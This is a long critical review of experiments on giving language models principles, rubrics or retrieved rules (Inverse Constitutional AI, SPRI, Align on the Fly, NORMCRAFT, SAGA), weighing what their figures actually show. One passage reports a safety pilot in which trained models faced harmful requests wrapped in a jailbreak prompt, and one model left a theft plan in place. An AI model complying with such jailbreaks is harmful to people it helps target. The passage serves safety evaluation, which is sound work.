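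An invented rubric shows how the first answer can outscore the better one. It gives one point each for saying that others could be hurt, that the seriousness must be established first, and that the choice is his if the danger is small. It gives two points for recommending a check that could reveal the danger. The first answer gets three points out of five and the better one gets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of scores that add up separate criteria, because an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones.

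A serious reply is that conformity is the right outcome if a community has chosen its principles carefully and the system's purpose is to follow them. On this view, an "independent" standard just brings in the values of whoever sets it. Klingefjord and colleagues, who built the moral graph, want something close to this.

I think the reply is right about the aim, but it doesn't justify the drive around the block. People who adopt a principle about establishing the danger presumably want the danger established, and few of them would accept that this answer does so. The reply defends conformity as the community's members would judge it, which is different from a judge model detecting the right phrases in the answer. The reply is also weaker when outsiders could be harmed. If a community held that the father should keep his keys however serious the danger, an answer saying so would conform perfectly,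 even though other people on the road never agreed to that value.

Researchers can test conformity against members' own choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of answers and people's stated choice between them. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices, and the method keeps the principles that best predict them. A model then receives the resulting constitution and tries to reproduce the choices.

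They did this for two groups of people born in different regions. For group A, GPT-4o reproduced 77.2 per cent of the choices with the group's own constitution, 58.3 per cent with none, and 50.0 per cent with group B's. For group B, the figures were 61.5 per cent with its own, 57.1 with none and 37.9 with group A's. The other group's constitution lowered the score in both cases, and for group B this drop accounts for most of the gap between the two constitutions. The scores are somewhat inflated, since each constitution was derived from the same 30 or 80 choices that GPT-4o then used it to predict. "Values" may also be too strong a word, as group A's constitutions mostly favoured shorter answers.

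### Targets that run against the model's default

On ordinary preference data, a model given no principles already agrees with people much of the time. A constitution can then raise agreement only a little, and any increase could come from the model applying its existing values better. The strongest remedy is to test with principles that favor answers the model would normally reject. Extra reasoning alone shouldn't produce those answers, because the model would still be reasoning from its existing values.

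Findeis and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers with human preferences. They reversed every preference, so the answer people had rejected counted as correct. In each of six runs, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage agreement with the labels.

| What the model used | Original labels | Reversed labels |
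|---|---|---|
| Its default judgement | 72.6 | 26.9 |
| Principles it wrote itself for each pair | 69.1 | 30.2 |
| Constitution extracted from the training pairs | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| Principles sampled at random from the candidates | not tested | 40.8 |
| Its default judgement, with each choice flipped | 28.0 | 72.3 |

The constitution did slightly worse than no constitution on the original labels but added 39.5 points on the reversed labels. Self-written principles are a useful control because they add text and a step of analysis but no information about the target. They added only 3.3 points, so writing and applying principles can explain very little of the constitution's gain.

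The random arm comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method. Findeis and colleagues drew some of the candidate principles at random instead of testing them and keeping the best, and agreement fell from 66.4 to 40.8 per cent. On a small synthetic dataset whose labels also opposed the model's preferences, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement fell from 84.4 to 31.1 per cent.

Random principles scored 13.9 points above GPT-4o's default of 26.9, but this gain may not come from the principles. The prompt included an instruction to choose randomly when no rule applied, and random choices are right half the time, so that instruction alone could raise the score. The 25.6-point gap between random and selected principles is also only a rough measure of how much good selection helps. The candidates came from the same reversed data, so some random draws fit the target and others probably favored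 the wrong answers.

A bigger problem is that flipping the model's default choices beat the constitution (last row of the table), so the single instruction "pick the worse answer" gives a model all the information it needs for this test. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", which then reverses its judgement even where no principle applies. The experiment shows that the principles gave the model information about the target, but not that the model applied each of them.

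A target unrelated to the model's preferences avoids this shortcut. Findeis and colleagues made one from three arbitrary rules favouring cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices matched the labels 37.8 per cent of the time by default, 62.2 per cent when flipped, 51.7 per cent with randomly sampled principles, and 86.7 per cent with the extracted constitution. This is better evidence that specific content matters, although the constitution was tested on the same 30 pairs it was extracted from.

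A poor result on reversed targets also needs careful interpretation. With constitutions that GPT-4o had written, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39.5 per cent on the reversed AlpacaEval labels, against 35.9 per cent by default. The same constitutions worked for GPT-4o, so the problem was the weaker model's ability to follow them (premise 4).

Extra reasoning can probably help a model follow an instruction even when the target is reversed and the model couldn't have guessed it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models on 1,012 instructions that go against their training, such as requests for deliberately wrong answers or code without comments. On the English questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 per cent and the non-thinking version 40.3. The thinking version did better on five of the eight types of instruction and worse on three, and the two versions differ in training as well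 as in thinking. If reasoning does help here, the gain would come from an interaction between the instruction's content and the extra reasoning steps.

### What later studies found on ordinary preferences

Follow-up work on Inverse Constitutional AI suggests that a constitution's content matters less as the data become more realistic. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) compared extracted constitutions with an unrelated one about topics such as cats and dogs. On a dataset in which GPT-4o had rewritten the preferred answers to follow known principles, the constitution from the original extraction method recovered 92.0 per cent of preferences, and the unrelated one recovered 62.5 per cent. On 500 real comparisons of harmlessness, the figures were 60.7 and 56.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

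Henneking and Beger then put each of two extracted constitutions into the prompt of a small Llama model and had AlpacaEval's judge compare the answers with the model's answers without a constitution. Each version with a constitution won 46.7 per cent of comparisons, with a standard error of 5.2 points. After a correction for length, the figures were 52.7 and 48.5 per cent. A constitution can therefore predict preferences quite well without noticeably improving a model's answers, at least when the model already has some alignment training and the test has about 100 instructions.

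Even a judge model's predictions of human choices don't come entirely from the principles it is given. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave the same principles to a judge model and to a simple majority vote, which counts how many principles favour each answer. The two agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. The judge matched human choices 64.5 per cent of the time and the vote 60.7. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the judge's accuracy to its own unstated way of weighing principles and filling gaps. When they refined the principles, the gap narrowed to 65.5 per cent for the judge and 64.6 for the vote. Measured compliance with a broad principle also depends partly on the judge, because different models disagreed about what a principle meant. When two judge models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the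 same answer about 73 per cent of the time, while a single model agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time across runs.

Reversed labels keep the judge's own preferences from inflating the score, but they reward the choice of worse answers, so success on them still shows compliance with the principle. A more useful test would target an answer that the model doesn't give by default and that is correct by an independent standard. Suppose the law where the father lives requires the family to report his diagnosis to the licensing authority, and the model's usual advice leaves this out. If the model critiqued its answer without being given the rule, it would probably still miss the duty, and a lawyer could grade the answer without seeing the prompt.

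## The SPRI experiments, which write principles for each query

Findeis and colleagues found that principles a model wrote for itself helped very little when the target ran against the model's preferences. Most requests don't involve that conflict, and on those a self-written principle might lead the model to include something it knows but would have left out. Zhan and colleagues built on this idea in SPRI (Situated-Principles), a method they released in February 2025. SPRI has the model write new principles for each query, whereas Bell and colleagues start from principles that someone has already written.

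Zhan and colleagues tested SPRI on emotional support, grading other models' answers, and producing training data. On average, it beat a plain prompt in all three tests, which they attribute to principles that fit each request.

### From a question to a checked answer

In conference slides from 2025, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the method with someone who asks what to do after their doctor warned them of a high risk of heart disease. SPRI handles the question in five steps.

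1. The base model, which will also write the answer, drafts principles for the question. It may first see some seed examples, each of which pairs a question with a good principle.
2. A separate critic model writes feedback on the principles and scores them from 1 to 5 for how useful they would be as guidance.
3. If the score is below 4, the base model rewrites the principles using the feedback. This continues until the score reaches 4 or the base model has made four rewrites.
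4. The base model answers the question with the final principles in its prompt.
5. The critic scores the answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principles, and the base model revises it under the same threshold and limit.

For the heart question, the principles were to fit the advice to the person's medical history, include evidence on prevention, and recommend consulting a professional. The answer contained advice to draw up a plan with the doctor and to work on risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure.

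The critic in every experiment was Prometheus-2-8x7B, an open model trained to give feedback. When the base model is asked to revise its draft in step 5, it receives the question, the draft and the feedback, but not the principles. The revision therefore depends on the critic's feedback to convey what the principles required.

SPRI probably made few revisions in practice. The procedure takes four calls if the critic accepts both first drafts, and each rewrite adds two more, one to revise and one to score again. In the emotional-support test, three of the base models averaged between 4.3 and 4.7 calls, and the fourth averaged 6.0. If these counts include the critic's calls, which seems likely because no average is below four, the first three models averaged well under half a rewrite per answer. In that case, SPRI mainly added the step of writing principles before the answer, and critique played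 a small part.

### Thirty posts from people in distress

The first test builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. For *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had psychologists write principles for cognitive reappraisal, which means helping people feel better by changing how they interpret a situation. The psychologists wrote one principle for each of six aspects of a situation, such as how responsible people feel for it and how much of it they can control. The principle on responsibility includes an instruction to reassure people who are worrying about things they aren't responsible for.

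For SPRI, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B answer 30 Reddit posts from people seeking support. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for alignment with the experts' principles. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Arm | Calls per answer | Alignment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 7.58 |
| Self-refine | 6 | 7.26 |
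| SPRI with one expert principle as its seed | 4.3 to 6.0 | 8.03 |
| SPRI with "default" principles as seeds | 4.3 to 5.9 | 7.70 |
| SPRI with no seed | 4.3 to 5.5 | 7.69 |
| One default principle, without SPRI | 6 | 4.37 |
| Expert principles, without SPRI | 6 | 8.43 |

The plain prompt asked the model to help the narrator reappraise the situation. Self-refine started with this prompt, then repeated the same request for a better version. SPRI was significantly better than the plain prompt for three of the four models. For GPT-4o-mini, its lead was 0.10, or three points in total across 30 answers.

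### A 45.62% drop that is mostly harm

Zhan and colleagues report that alignment was 45.62% lower with a default principle alone than with SPRI, and they take this as evidence that principles need to fit the context. But all six default principles, which they call generic, are about particular topics, such as greeting a client from Saudi Arabia, sex education in American schools, and exceptions to a state's abortion ban. These principles are mismatched to a query from someone panicking about exams.

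SPRI scored 3.66 points above the default principle but only 0.45 above the plain prompt, which had no principle. The other 3.21 points, or 88 per cent of the gap, are harm from the mismatched default principle. Scores for factual consistency with the post, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggest why. With the default principle, they fell from 1.00 to 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.92 to 0.02 for Mixtral, so these models' answers were largely no longer about the person's situation.

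The default-principle arm also didn't run SPRI's critique loop. An appendix lists two versions of this arm, one with a single call and one with six. The reported drop is for the six-call version, which appears to follow a procedure from the 2024 study in which the model rewrites its answer several times, with a principle in the prompt each time and no separate critic. The single-call version scored 6.14, a drop of about 23 per cent.

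The expert principles also have a one-call and a six-call version, so the appendix contains a small factorial experiment that the paper doesn't discuss.

| Principle in the prompt | One call | Six calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 7.26 |
| Default (mismatched) | 6.14 | 4.37 |
| Expert | 8.69 | 8.43 |

This table separates the effect of a principle's content from the effect of extra steps better than any comparison involving SPRI itself. Expert principles added about 1.1 points over no principle with one call and about 1.2 with six, so their benefit barely depended on the number of calls. The content effect looks far larger when the mismatched principle is the control, at about 2.5 points with one call and 4.1 with six, because repeated rewriting lowered the control's score so much. The extra calls lowered the score in every row.

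The one-call results also affect the claim that SPRI performs as well as expert principles. Zhan and colleagues used the six-call expert results in their main comparison and described them as the better of the two versions. The six-call version scored higher on empathy for three of the four models, but the one-call version scored higher on alignment for all four. SPRI achieved about 40 per cent of the gain that expert principles brought in the one-call version.

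### What the expert seed contributed

SPRI's alignment score fell from 8.03 to 7.69 without a seed example taken from the experts' own principles. Its gain over the plain prompt fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, a loss of about three-quarters. Without the seed, SPRI was significantly better than the plain prompt only for Llama-3-8B, and it was significantly worse for GPT-4o-mini. Zhan and colleagues report the fall in score as 4.13% and cite it as evidence that SPRI is robust to the choice of seed, but the percentage is small only because it is a share of the whole score rather than of the gain.

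Replacing the expert seed with default principles gave 7.70, almost the same as having no seed. The comparison is fairly well controlled because both versions run the full procedure with the same critic. The expert seed's 0.32-point advantage came from its content, since having examples to imitate didn't help on its own.

The seed could have helped in two ways. It may have shown the model what professional guidance looks like, a legitimate benefit that would carry over to new situations. Or it may have revealed part of the scoring key, because it was one of the six texts the judge used to score answers. If Zhan and colleagues used the same seed for every post, and the six aspects came up equally often, the judge scored about a sixth of the answers against the same text the model had seen as an example.

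A useful control would give the plain prompt the same expert principle, with no loops. If this control also scored about 8.03, the rest of SPRI would have added nothing on this test.

### Alignment, empathy and the judge

The alignment score is circular in the way described earlier, because it measures adherence to the experts' own principles. Zhan and colleagues (2024) call it "a direct evaluation of instruction-following". In their study, psychologists gave GPT-4 Turbo 7.31 out of 10 for alignment when it had the principles in a single call, and gave 5.79 to answers written by a psychology doctoral student on the research team. The model may have given better support than the student, or it may just have followed the wording of the criteria more closely.

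The 2024 study controlled for extra reasoning with an arm in which the model first stated how the person saw the relevant aspect of the situation, such as their own responsibility, and then answered without a principle. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's alignment score from 3.88 to 4.69, compared with 7.31 for the expert principles, and lowered Llama-2-13B's from 6.25 to 5.31. The added analysis therefore explains little of the principles' effect on this score, as one would expect when the principles contain the scoring criteria.

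No psychologist rated SPRI's answers. Zhan and colleagues relied on the GPT-4 judge and wrote that its scores had correlated strongly with psychologists' ratings, but the 2024 study calls the agreement moderate. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge and the psychologists reached 0.21 for alignment, while the psychologists reached 0.45 among themselves. The judge also seems to score answers closer together than psychologists do. For Mistral-7B, expert principles raised the psychologists' average from 4.36 to 6.50, and the judge's average, over a larger set of answers, from 6.79 to 7.55. Psychologists' ratings might therefore show a larger lead for SPRI than the small one the judge found, but they might also show none, because the test used only 30 posts and the judge is noisy.

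The empathy scores are better evidence for SPRI, because the expert principles don't define empathy. Out of 5, the plain prompt averaged 4.33, the expert principles 4.34, SPRI without a seed 4.61, and SPRI with the expert seed 4.69. Most of SPRI's gain over the plain prompt remained without the seed, and both versions scored higher than the expert principles.

The text of the principles suggests why. For a post from someone left isolated by the pandemic, the expert principle was to have the person break the problem into manageable steps, with something like a to-do list. The principles that Llama-3.1-70B wrote began with an instruction to validate the person's emotions, and its answer opened by praising the courage it takes to share such struggles. This makes it quite plausible that the content of the self-written principles raised the empathy scores. But the advice to validate people's feelings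 fits almost any post in this test, so a fixed instruction to do so, which no arm tested, might have worked just as well.

### Writing rubrics for graders

In the second test, the principles were grading rubrics. Each task in the benchmark BiGGen Bench has its own human-written rubric, which describes what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. One task asks for a translation into English but gives examples that translate French into German. Under its rubric, an accurate English translation earns a 5 and an accurate German one earns a 1.

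Zhan and colleagues asked four models to grade 2,780 answers to 695 tasks and measured how well the grades correlated with people's ratings. SPRI generated a rubric for each task, using three expert rubrics from the same category as seeds. The table shows the correlations averaged over the four models. It includes two of the eight task categories, safety and planning, because they differ so much.

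| Rubric given to the grader | All tasks | Safety | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request for a rating) | 0.345 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| One general rubric for every task | 0.350 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Default principles | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| SPRI with no seeds | 0.341 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| SPRI with three expert rubrics as seeds | 0.393 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Expert rubric for the task | 0.465 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

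The general rubric covers qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth. It is truly generic, so it is a much better control than the default principles. SPRI with seeds beat it by 0.043, but SPRI without seeds was no better than the general rubric or the plain request. The plain request was never tested with the same three expert rubrics as examples, so this test, like the first, leaves open whether the seeds explain the gain.

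Self-written rubrics without seeds improved grading on safety but made it worse on planning, a difference that is not visible in the overall average. On planning, the graders did as well with no rubric as with the expert one, so a rubric could add little. On safety, the expert rubrics contained a great deal that the graders didn't work out for themselves.

SPRI failed for one model, Mixtral. Its grades correlated with human ratings at 0.307 with the plain request, 0.288 with SPRI and 0.367 with the expert rubrics. Mixtral could evidently use a good rubric, but its grades matched human ratings less well with the rubrics it wrote than with no rubric.

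The default principles again hurt performance, but how much depended on the model. Compared with SPRI, they lowered the correlation by 88.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 62.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Prometheus, which served as the critic throughout, scored 0.308 with a default principle and 0.311 with the plain request. Perhaps the more capable models followed the useless rubric more closely.

Human ratings are a more independent target than adherence to a principle, but not fully independent. The human raters also used the expert rubrics, so SPRI's task was partly to generate principles that matched the criteria the raters had been given.

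### Training smaller models on the answers

The third test measures principle-conditioned prompting indirectly, through other models trained on the answers it produces. Llama-3-70B answered questions from two public datasets using several methods. Zhan and colleagues then trained six smaller models on the answers from each method and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smaller models were never given the principles. The table gives each method's average score over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

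| How Llama-3-70B wrote the training answers | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.8 |
| With the default principles in the prompt | 53.9 |
| With 16 general rules and worked examples of reasoning from them | 53.9 |
| Self-refine | 53.9 |
| SPRI | 56.5 |

In its best result, SPRI scored higher than every other way of producing training answers in all 12 combinations. Its seeds were the default principles, so no expert had supplied anything close to the scoring criteria. TruthfulQA also has its own answer key, which doesn't depend on the principles. Self-refine was a fairer comparison here than in the first test, because Llama-3-70B wrote feedback on each draft and scored it from 1 to 5, with the same threshold and limit as SPRI.

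Default principles alone added 1.1 points to the direct answer's score, and so did self-refine. If the two gains are additive, default principles with a critique loop would score about 55.0, about 1.5 points below SPRI. That gap would include the effect of better-fitting principles, but also the effects of the separate critic and the extra analysis needed to write principles for each question.

The experiment lacks the arm that would check this, which would put the default principles through the full answer loop with Prometheus as the critic. If that arm scored 55, principles written for each question could still have some benefit. If it scored 56.5, they would have gained nothing over using the same irrelevant principles every time. It could also score below 53.9, since repeated rewriting with default principles did so much harm in the emotional-support test.

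The 12 wins provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would. SPRI produced one set of answers for each dataset, and all six smaller models trained on those two sets. If one set happened to suit TruthfulQA, all six models would benefit.

The gain was also mostly confined to this benchmark. The methods performed similarly on five others, which covered knowledge, reasoning and common sense. SPRI often generated principles about considering both sides of a question, which probably helps with questions built around misconceptions. A fixed instruction to consider both sides and question the premise might have produced a similar gain.

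Zhan and colleagues also write that SPRI consistently outperformed the untrained models on TruthfulQA, but in their table Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 66.1% before this training and 56.4% or 58.0% after it, depending on the dataset.

### How far the results support fitted principles

Zhan and colleagues have a reasonable argument that extra attempts don't explain their results. In the emotional-support test, self-refine used at least as many calls as SPRI and did worse than a single plain answer. SPRI seems to have revised rather little. In the training test, where self-refine had a proper critique loop, SPRI still scored 2.6 points higher. The expert arm shows that a good principle can raise alignment without extra calls, and the empathy results show a gain on a quality the expert principles didn't define.

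These results make it unlikely that SPRI's gains come only from second attempts. They don't separate the effect of a fitted principle from the effect of the reasoning that goes into writing one. Without a seed, everything in the principle comes from the model that will write the answer, so the principle is also a kind of plan. A model asked for a short analysis of the person's needs might write much the same thing and benefit just as much.

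Swapping principles between posts would separate the effect of the principles from that of extra reasoning better than any arm in the SPRI paper does. Each post would receive the principles that SPRI had written for a different person, then go through the same answer loop. The number of principles, their style and the critic would stay the same, and only the principles' fit to the post would change. The test would still need a plain-prompt arm to measure any harm from the swap. I expect the swapped principles would do quite well on empathy, because so much of their advice is about validating feelings and seeking support.

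SPRI also used a separate critic model, which complicates the comparison further because the plain prompt and self-refine didn't have one. Only the rubric test includes a comparison without a second model, because Prometheus, the critic, was also used as a base model there. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.311 with the plain request, 0.297 with SPRI and no seeds, and 0.333 with SPRI and expert seeds. The seeds again account for the whole gain, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

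Newer models have replaced all of those used in the SPRI experiments. They may write better principles, but they are also more likely to give a good answer without any. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments, with either the original or newer models.

In *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform*, rewriting retrieved principles to suit the task gave Qwen3.8-Max a small gain and DeepSeek-v4-Flash an even smaller one, of 1.3 points. The experiment did not test rewriting the principles without regard to the task.

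*Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small pilot posted on the Alignment Forum, comes closer to making the missing comparison. Its author had Mistral-7B critique and revise answers to harmful requests, using either a random principle from Anthropic's constitution or one chosen to match the problems in the draft. The author then trained the model on the results. Matching might help because an irrelevant principle can misdirect the critique. In one example, the model was told to use a principle about misogyny to critique a plan for stealing an iPhone, and it removed a supposed hint of gender bias but left the plan in place.

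The model trained with matched principles still did worse than the one trained with random principles, scoring 5.81 out of 10 for helpfulness against 6.01. It also resisted only 4 of 10 harmful requests that came with a well-known jailbreak prompt, while the random-principle model resisted all 10. But the matched arm had discarded about 60 per cent of its examples because the model had found no problem in them to match with a principle. A third arm kept those examples and gave them random principles, so it had as much data as the random arm. It scored 6.15 for helpfulness and also resisted all 10 requests. With the amount of data held equal, matching about 40 per cent of the principles made no difference to safety on this very small test and came with a slight gain in helpfulness that may well be noise.

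## Whether retrieving the right principle matters

SPRI generates its principles, but many systems retrieve them from an existing store, such as a legal code or a bank of survey answers. Retrieval sometimes fails, and if researchers know how often, they can use the failures to measure the content effect.

### Precision, recall and hit rate

Let *R* be the set of principles a system retrieves for a question, and *F* the set of all principles in the store that fit the question.

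- **Precision** is the share of *R* that is also in *F*.
- **Recall** is the share of *F* that is also in *R*.
- **Hit rate** is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved principle fits.

Suppose the store holds three principles that fit the question about the father's driving: one on establishing the danger, one on admitting what you don't know, and one on breaking bad news gently. If the system retrieves four principles, including the first two of these, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and the question counts as a hit.

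Benchmarks built around rules define *F* with a reference set for each question. *RuleWeaver* (2026) gives models scenarios that need several rules and compares the rules each answer cites with the required ones. When the rules came from a single source, the highest recall of any model was about 73 per cent. This measures the rules a model used, which may differ from the rules in its prompt. The strictest measure in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) counts only as many retrieved rules as the question requires, so *R* and *F* are the same size and precision equals recall.

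Recall is hard to measure in a store of a million laws because nobody can list every principle that fits. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) considers measures that don't need the total number of relevant items, and suggests having a language model judge whether the top results are relevant. People should check at least a sample of these judgements, because a model that labels a principle irrelevant may also fail to use it when answering. Its labels would then predict its scores because both depend on the same judgement, even if that judgement is wrong.

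Principles that fit the same case can also conflict. "Protect other road users" and "respect his independence" both apply to the father. If labellers accept only the one that leads to the answer they prefer, they are measuring agreement with their own verdict rather than whether the principle fits.

### The mixture formula

Suppose a system retrieves one principle for each question, and let *p* be the share of questions for which it fits. Measured against having no principle, the average gain is

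gain = *p* × (gain when the match is right) + (1 − *p*) × (gain when the match is wrong).

This is just an average over two groups of questions. If the prompt holds several principles, *p* can be the hit rate, although this treats a question with one fitting principle the same as a question with four.

Researchers seldom know the two gains separately, so they often use the gain from an oracle arm as the gain when the match is right. This assumes that correctly matched questions benefit from the right principle as much as the average question does.

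### Legal rules for exam questions

*Align on the Fly* (2023) introduced On-the-fly Preference Optimization, which involves no training despite its name. The system stores 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws and regulations. For each question, it finds the rules whose numerical representations are closest to the question's and puts them in the prompt. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

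In one test, GPT-4 answered 411 law questions that it had written from randomly chosen rules. It scored 84.43 per cent without rules, 94.65 with retrieved rules, and 97.81 with the oracle rules, which were the ones used to write the questions. Retrieved rules therefore added 10.22 points and oracle rules added 13.38. If a wrong rule adds *w* points, the mixture formula gives *p* = (10.22 − *w*) / (13.38 − *w*), where *p* is the share of questions for which retrieval found the right rule.

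| Points added by a wrong rule | Implied share of right matches |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.76 |
| +5 | 0.62 |

The same three scores could come from a good retriever whose mistakes do harm or a mediocre one whose mistakes still help. The study didn't measure how often the retrieved rules were relevant, which is needed to tell these apart. It also had no random-rule arm, which would have given a rough value for *w*.

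The results for other models show that assuming *w* is zero is unsafe. All 15 models in the study used the same retriever on the same questions, so *p* should be about the same for each. If wrong rules had no effect, *p* would equal the gain from retrieved rules divided by the gain from oracle rules. But that ratio ranges from 0.58 for Qwen-Chat-7B to 1.04 for ChatGLM2-6B, and *p* is a share, so it can't exceed 1. Some of the spread is chance, since ChatGLM2-6B's retrieved and oracle scores differ by a single question. Wrong rules may also have helped some models and hurt others.

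The generated questions also favour retrieval. One is about a company in Guangzhou whose school bus breaks down, and which puts that bus's official plate on a replacement bus that has no plate of its own. The city's school bus regulations answer this directly, and few models are likely to know them. Each question had to name the place concerned, and the retriever used place names to narrow its search, which made the right regulation easier to find. The result shows that specific content can matter a great deal when the model lacks a fact. Written reasoning can't explain the gain, because the models didn't write any.

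Gains were smaller on most of the questions that weren't written from the stored rules.

| Test | Written from the stored rules? | Average gain, 15 models (points) | GPT-4's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated law questions | Yes | 8.25 | 10.22 |
| Law exam questions | No | 3.31 | 5.04 |
| Generated professional ethics questions | Yes | 3.16 | 1.14 |
| Everyday social norms | No | 3.71 | 0.45 |
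| Basic morality questions from school | No | 0.65 | 1.75 |

On basic morality, six of the 15 models did worse with retrieved rules. The rules came from middle-school textbooks and include advice that capable models hardly need, such as caring for others with goodwill. But Llama2-Chat-7B scored only 35 per cent and still gained nothing, perhaps because it handled the Chinese text poorly. These questions had no oracle arm, so we can't tell whether the retriever missed useful rules or the store had none.

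*Align on the Fly* also varied how much retrieved text could enter the prompt. Allowing more text can only raise recall, but it tends to lower precision because the closest rules come first. For XuanYuan-70B on the generated law questions, raising the length limit from 200 to 1,000 increased accuracy from 86.62 to 94.16 per cent. Raising it to 2,000 lowered accuracy by less than a point. On these questions, leaving out the right rule reduced accuracy much more than including some wrong ones.

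### What a wrong principle does

A random-rule arm would measure *w* properly only if the retriever's mistakes were like random rules, and they usually aren't, because a retriever looks for text similar to the question. An earlier study of factual questions found that documents similar to the question but without the answer reduced accuracy, while unrelated documents could raise it by up to about 35 per cent. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the gain from unrelated documents in the original set-up, but it shrank or disappeared with less restrictive prompts and decoding settings. A positive *w* is therefore somewhat suspect, and a *w* measured with random rules may not apply to wrong rules that resemble the question.

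In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that wrong principles can do serious harm. They gave a small model cultural norms to use in its answers and measured coverage, the share of answers with at least one claim that matched the reference norms. For each question, the system retrieved three norms from a store of 2,016 items, and a larger model wrote the others. The table also includes accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

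| What the small model received | Coverage, SafeWorld (%) | Coverage, CultureBank (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Its own reasoning from an extra call | 57.6 | 77.1 | 93.9 |
| Norms retrieved by shared keywords | 50.9 | 45.3 | 93.9 |
| Norms retrieved by similar meaning | 49.1 | 50.1 | 93.8 |
| Norms written by a larger model | 72.7 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
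| Norms written by that model after training on norms | 76.8 | 81.6 | 97.7 |

On CultureBank, keyword retrieval lowered coverage by 36 points. If fitting norms never lower coverage on average, the mixture formula implies that wrong norms lowered it by at least 36 points, whatever the value of *p*. On the multiple-choice test, the same method lowered the score by 0.1 points. A model choosing among given options can probably ignore an irrelevant norm, but a model giving open-ended advice may build its answer around one. A *w* near zero is therefore more plausible for the multiple-choice tests in *Align on the Fly* than for ordinary conversation.

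Written norms added at least 20 points on SafeWorld, about four times as much as an extra reasoning call. But they also brought in the larger model's knowledge, so the norms' fit isn't the only possible reason for the gain. The store the retriever searched came from different datasets and might not have contained the right norms. Coverage is also a compliance score.

### Similar examples and random ones

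*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) compared deliberate selection with random selection, using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and immigration. The model had to fill a gap in a survey statement, for example with "agree" or "disagree". Before each question, the prompt showed five other survey statements, completed with the target country's majority answer. These statements express values rather than give instructions, but they play the same part as principles.

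Without examples, Llama3-8B contradicted the majority American answer at least once in ten attempts on 117 of 237 survey questions. For these questions, Choenni and Shutova tried choosing examples at random and by most similar wording, each from either the whole survey or the same category. Choosing the most similar wording from the whole survey worked best of the four methods. It improved alignment on 73 per cent of the questions, left it unchanged on 9 per cent and worsened it on 18 per cent.

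Some of the similar examples nearly gave the answer away. For the statement that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, all five examples were about immigration, and one was a disagreement that it increases the crime rate. A model could get this right by continuing the pattern, without any wider grasp of American values. When Choenni and Shutova asked the model to explain its answers, its explanation in a few cases was that it should agree because the earlier statements agreed. Leaving out near-duplicate questions would show how much of the benefit remains.

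The random examples also came from the American survey, so they gave the model some information about the country whose values it should reflect. The gap between similar and random examples therefore measures how much it helps for the examples to be close to the topic. No arm showed the same similar statements with another country's majority answers, which would help measure how much the right country's values matter.

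The 73 per cent figure would look less impressive beside a repeat of the original prompt, because some scores would rise by chance. A model that agrees with the majority nine times in ten on a question has about a one-in-three chance of agreeing all ten times in the next ten runs, which would count as an improvement. The analysis also left out questions that started with a perfect score, so any harm the examples did there would not show. The comparison with random examples is more trustworthy because chance affects both arms.

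In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on tasks with independent answer keys. GPT-4-Turbo analysed mistakes that weaker models had made on training questions and wrote advice for avoiding them. For each new question, the system retrieved advice attached to similar questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, retrieved advice beat randomly selected advice with every prompting method tested, and random advice sometimes did worse than no advice.

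This is better evidence than the survey results that matching matters, because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on the wording of the advice. But part of the gap again comes from the control making results worse, and Sun and colleagues didn't have people label which random draws fitted.

### Retrieving experience and adapting principles

A matched principle may be too abstract to use. *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* presents SAGA, an agent system that distils its records of past attempts into summaries, procedures and principles. The paper's ablation adds these in stages.

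| What the agent retrieved | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.4 | 25.0 |
| Raw records | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| Summaries and procedures instead | 64.5 | 55.0 |
| The same, plus principles as written | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| The same, with principles adapted to the task | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| The same, plus checks of each action against the principles | 67.0 | 56.2 |

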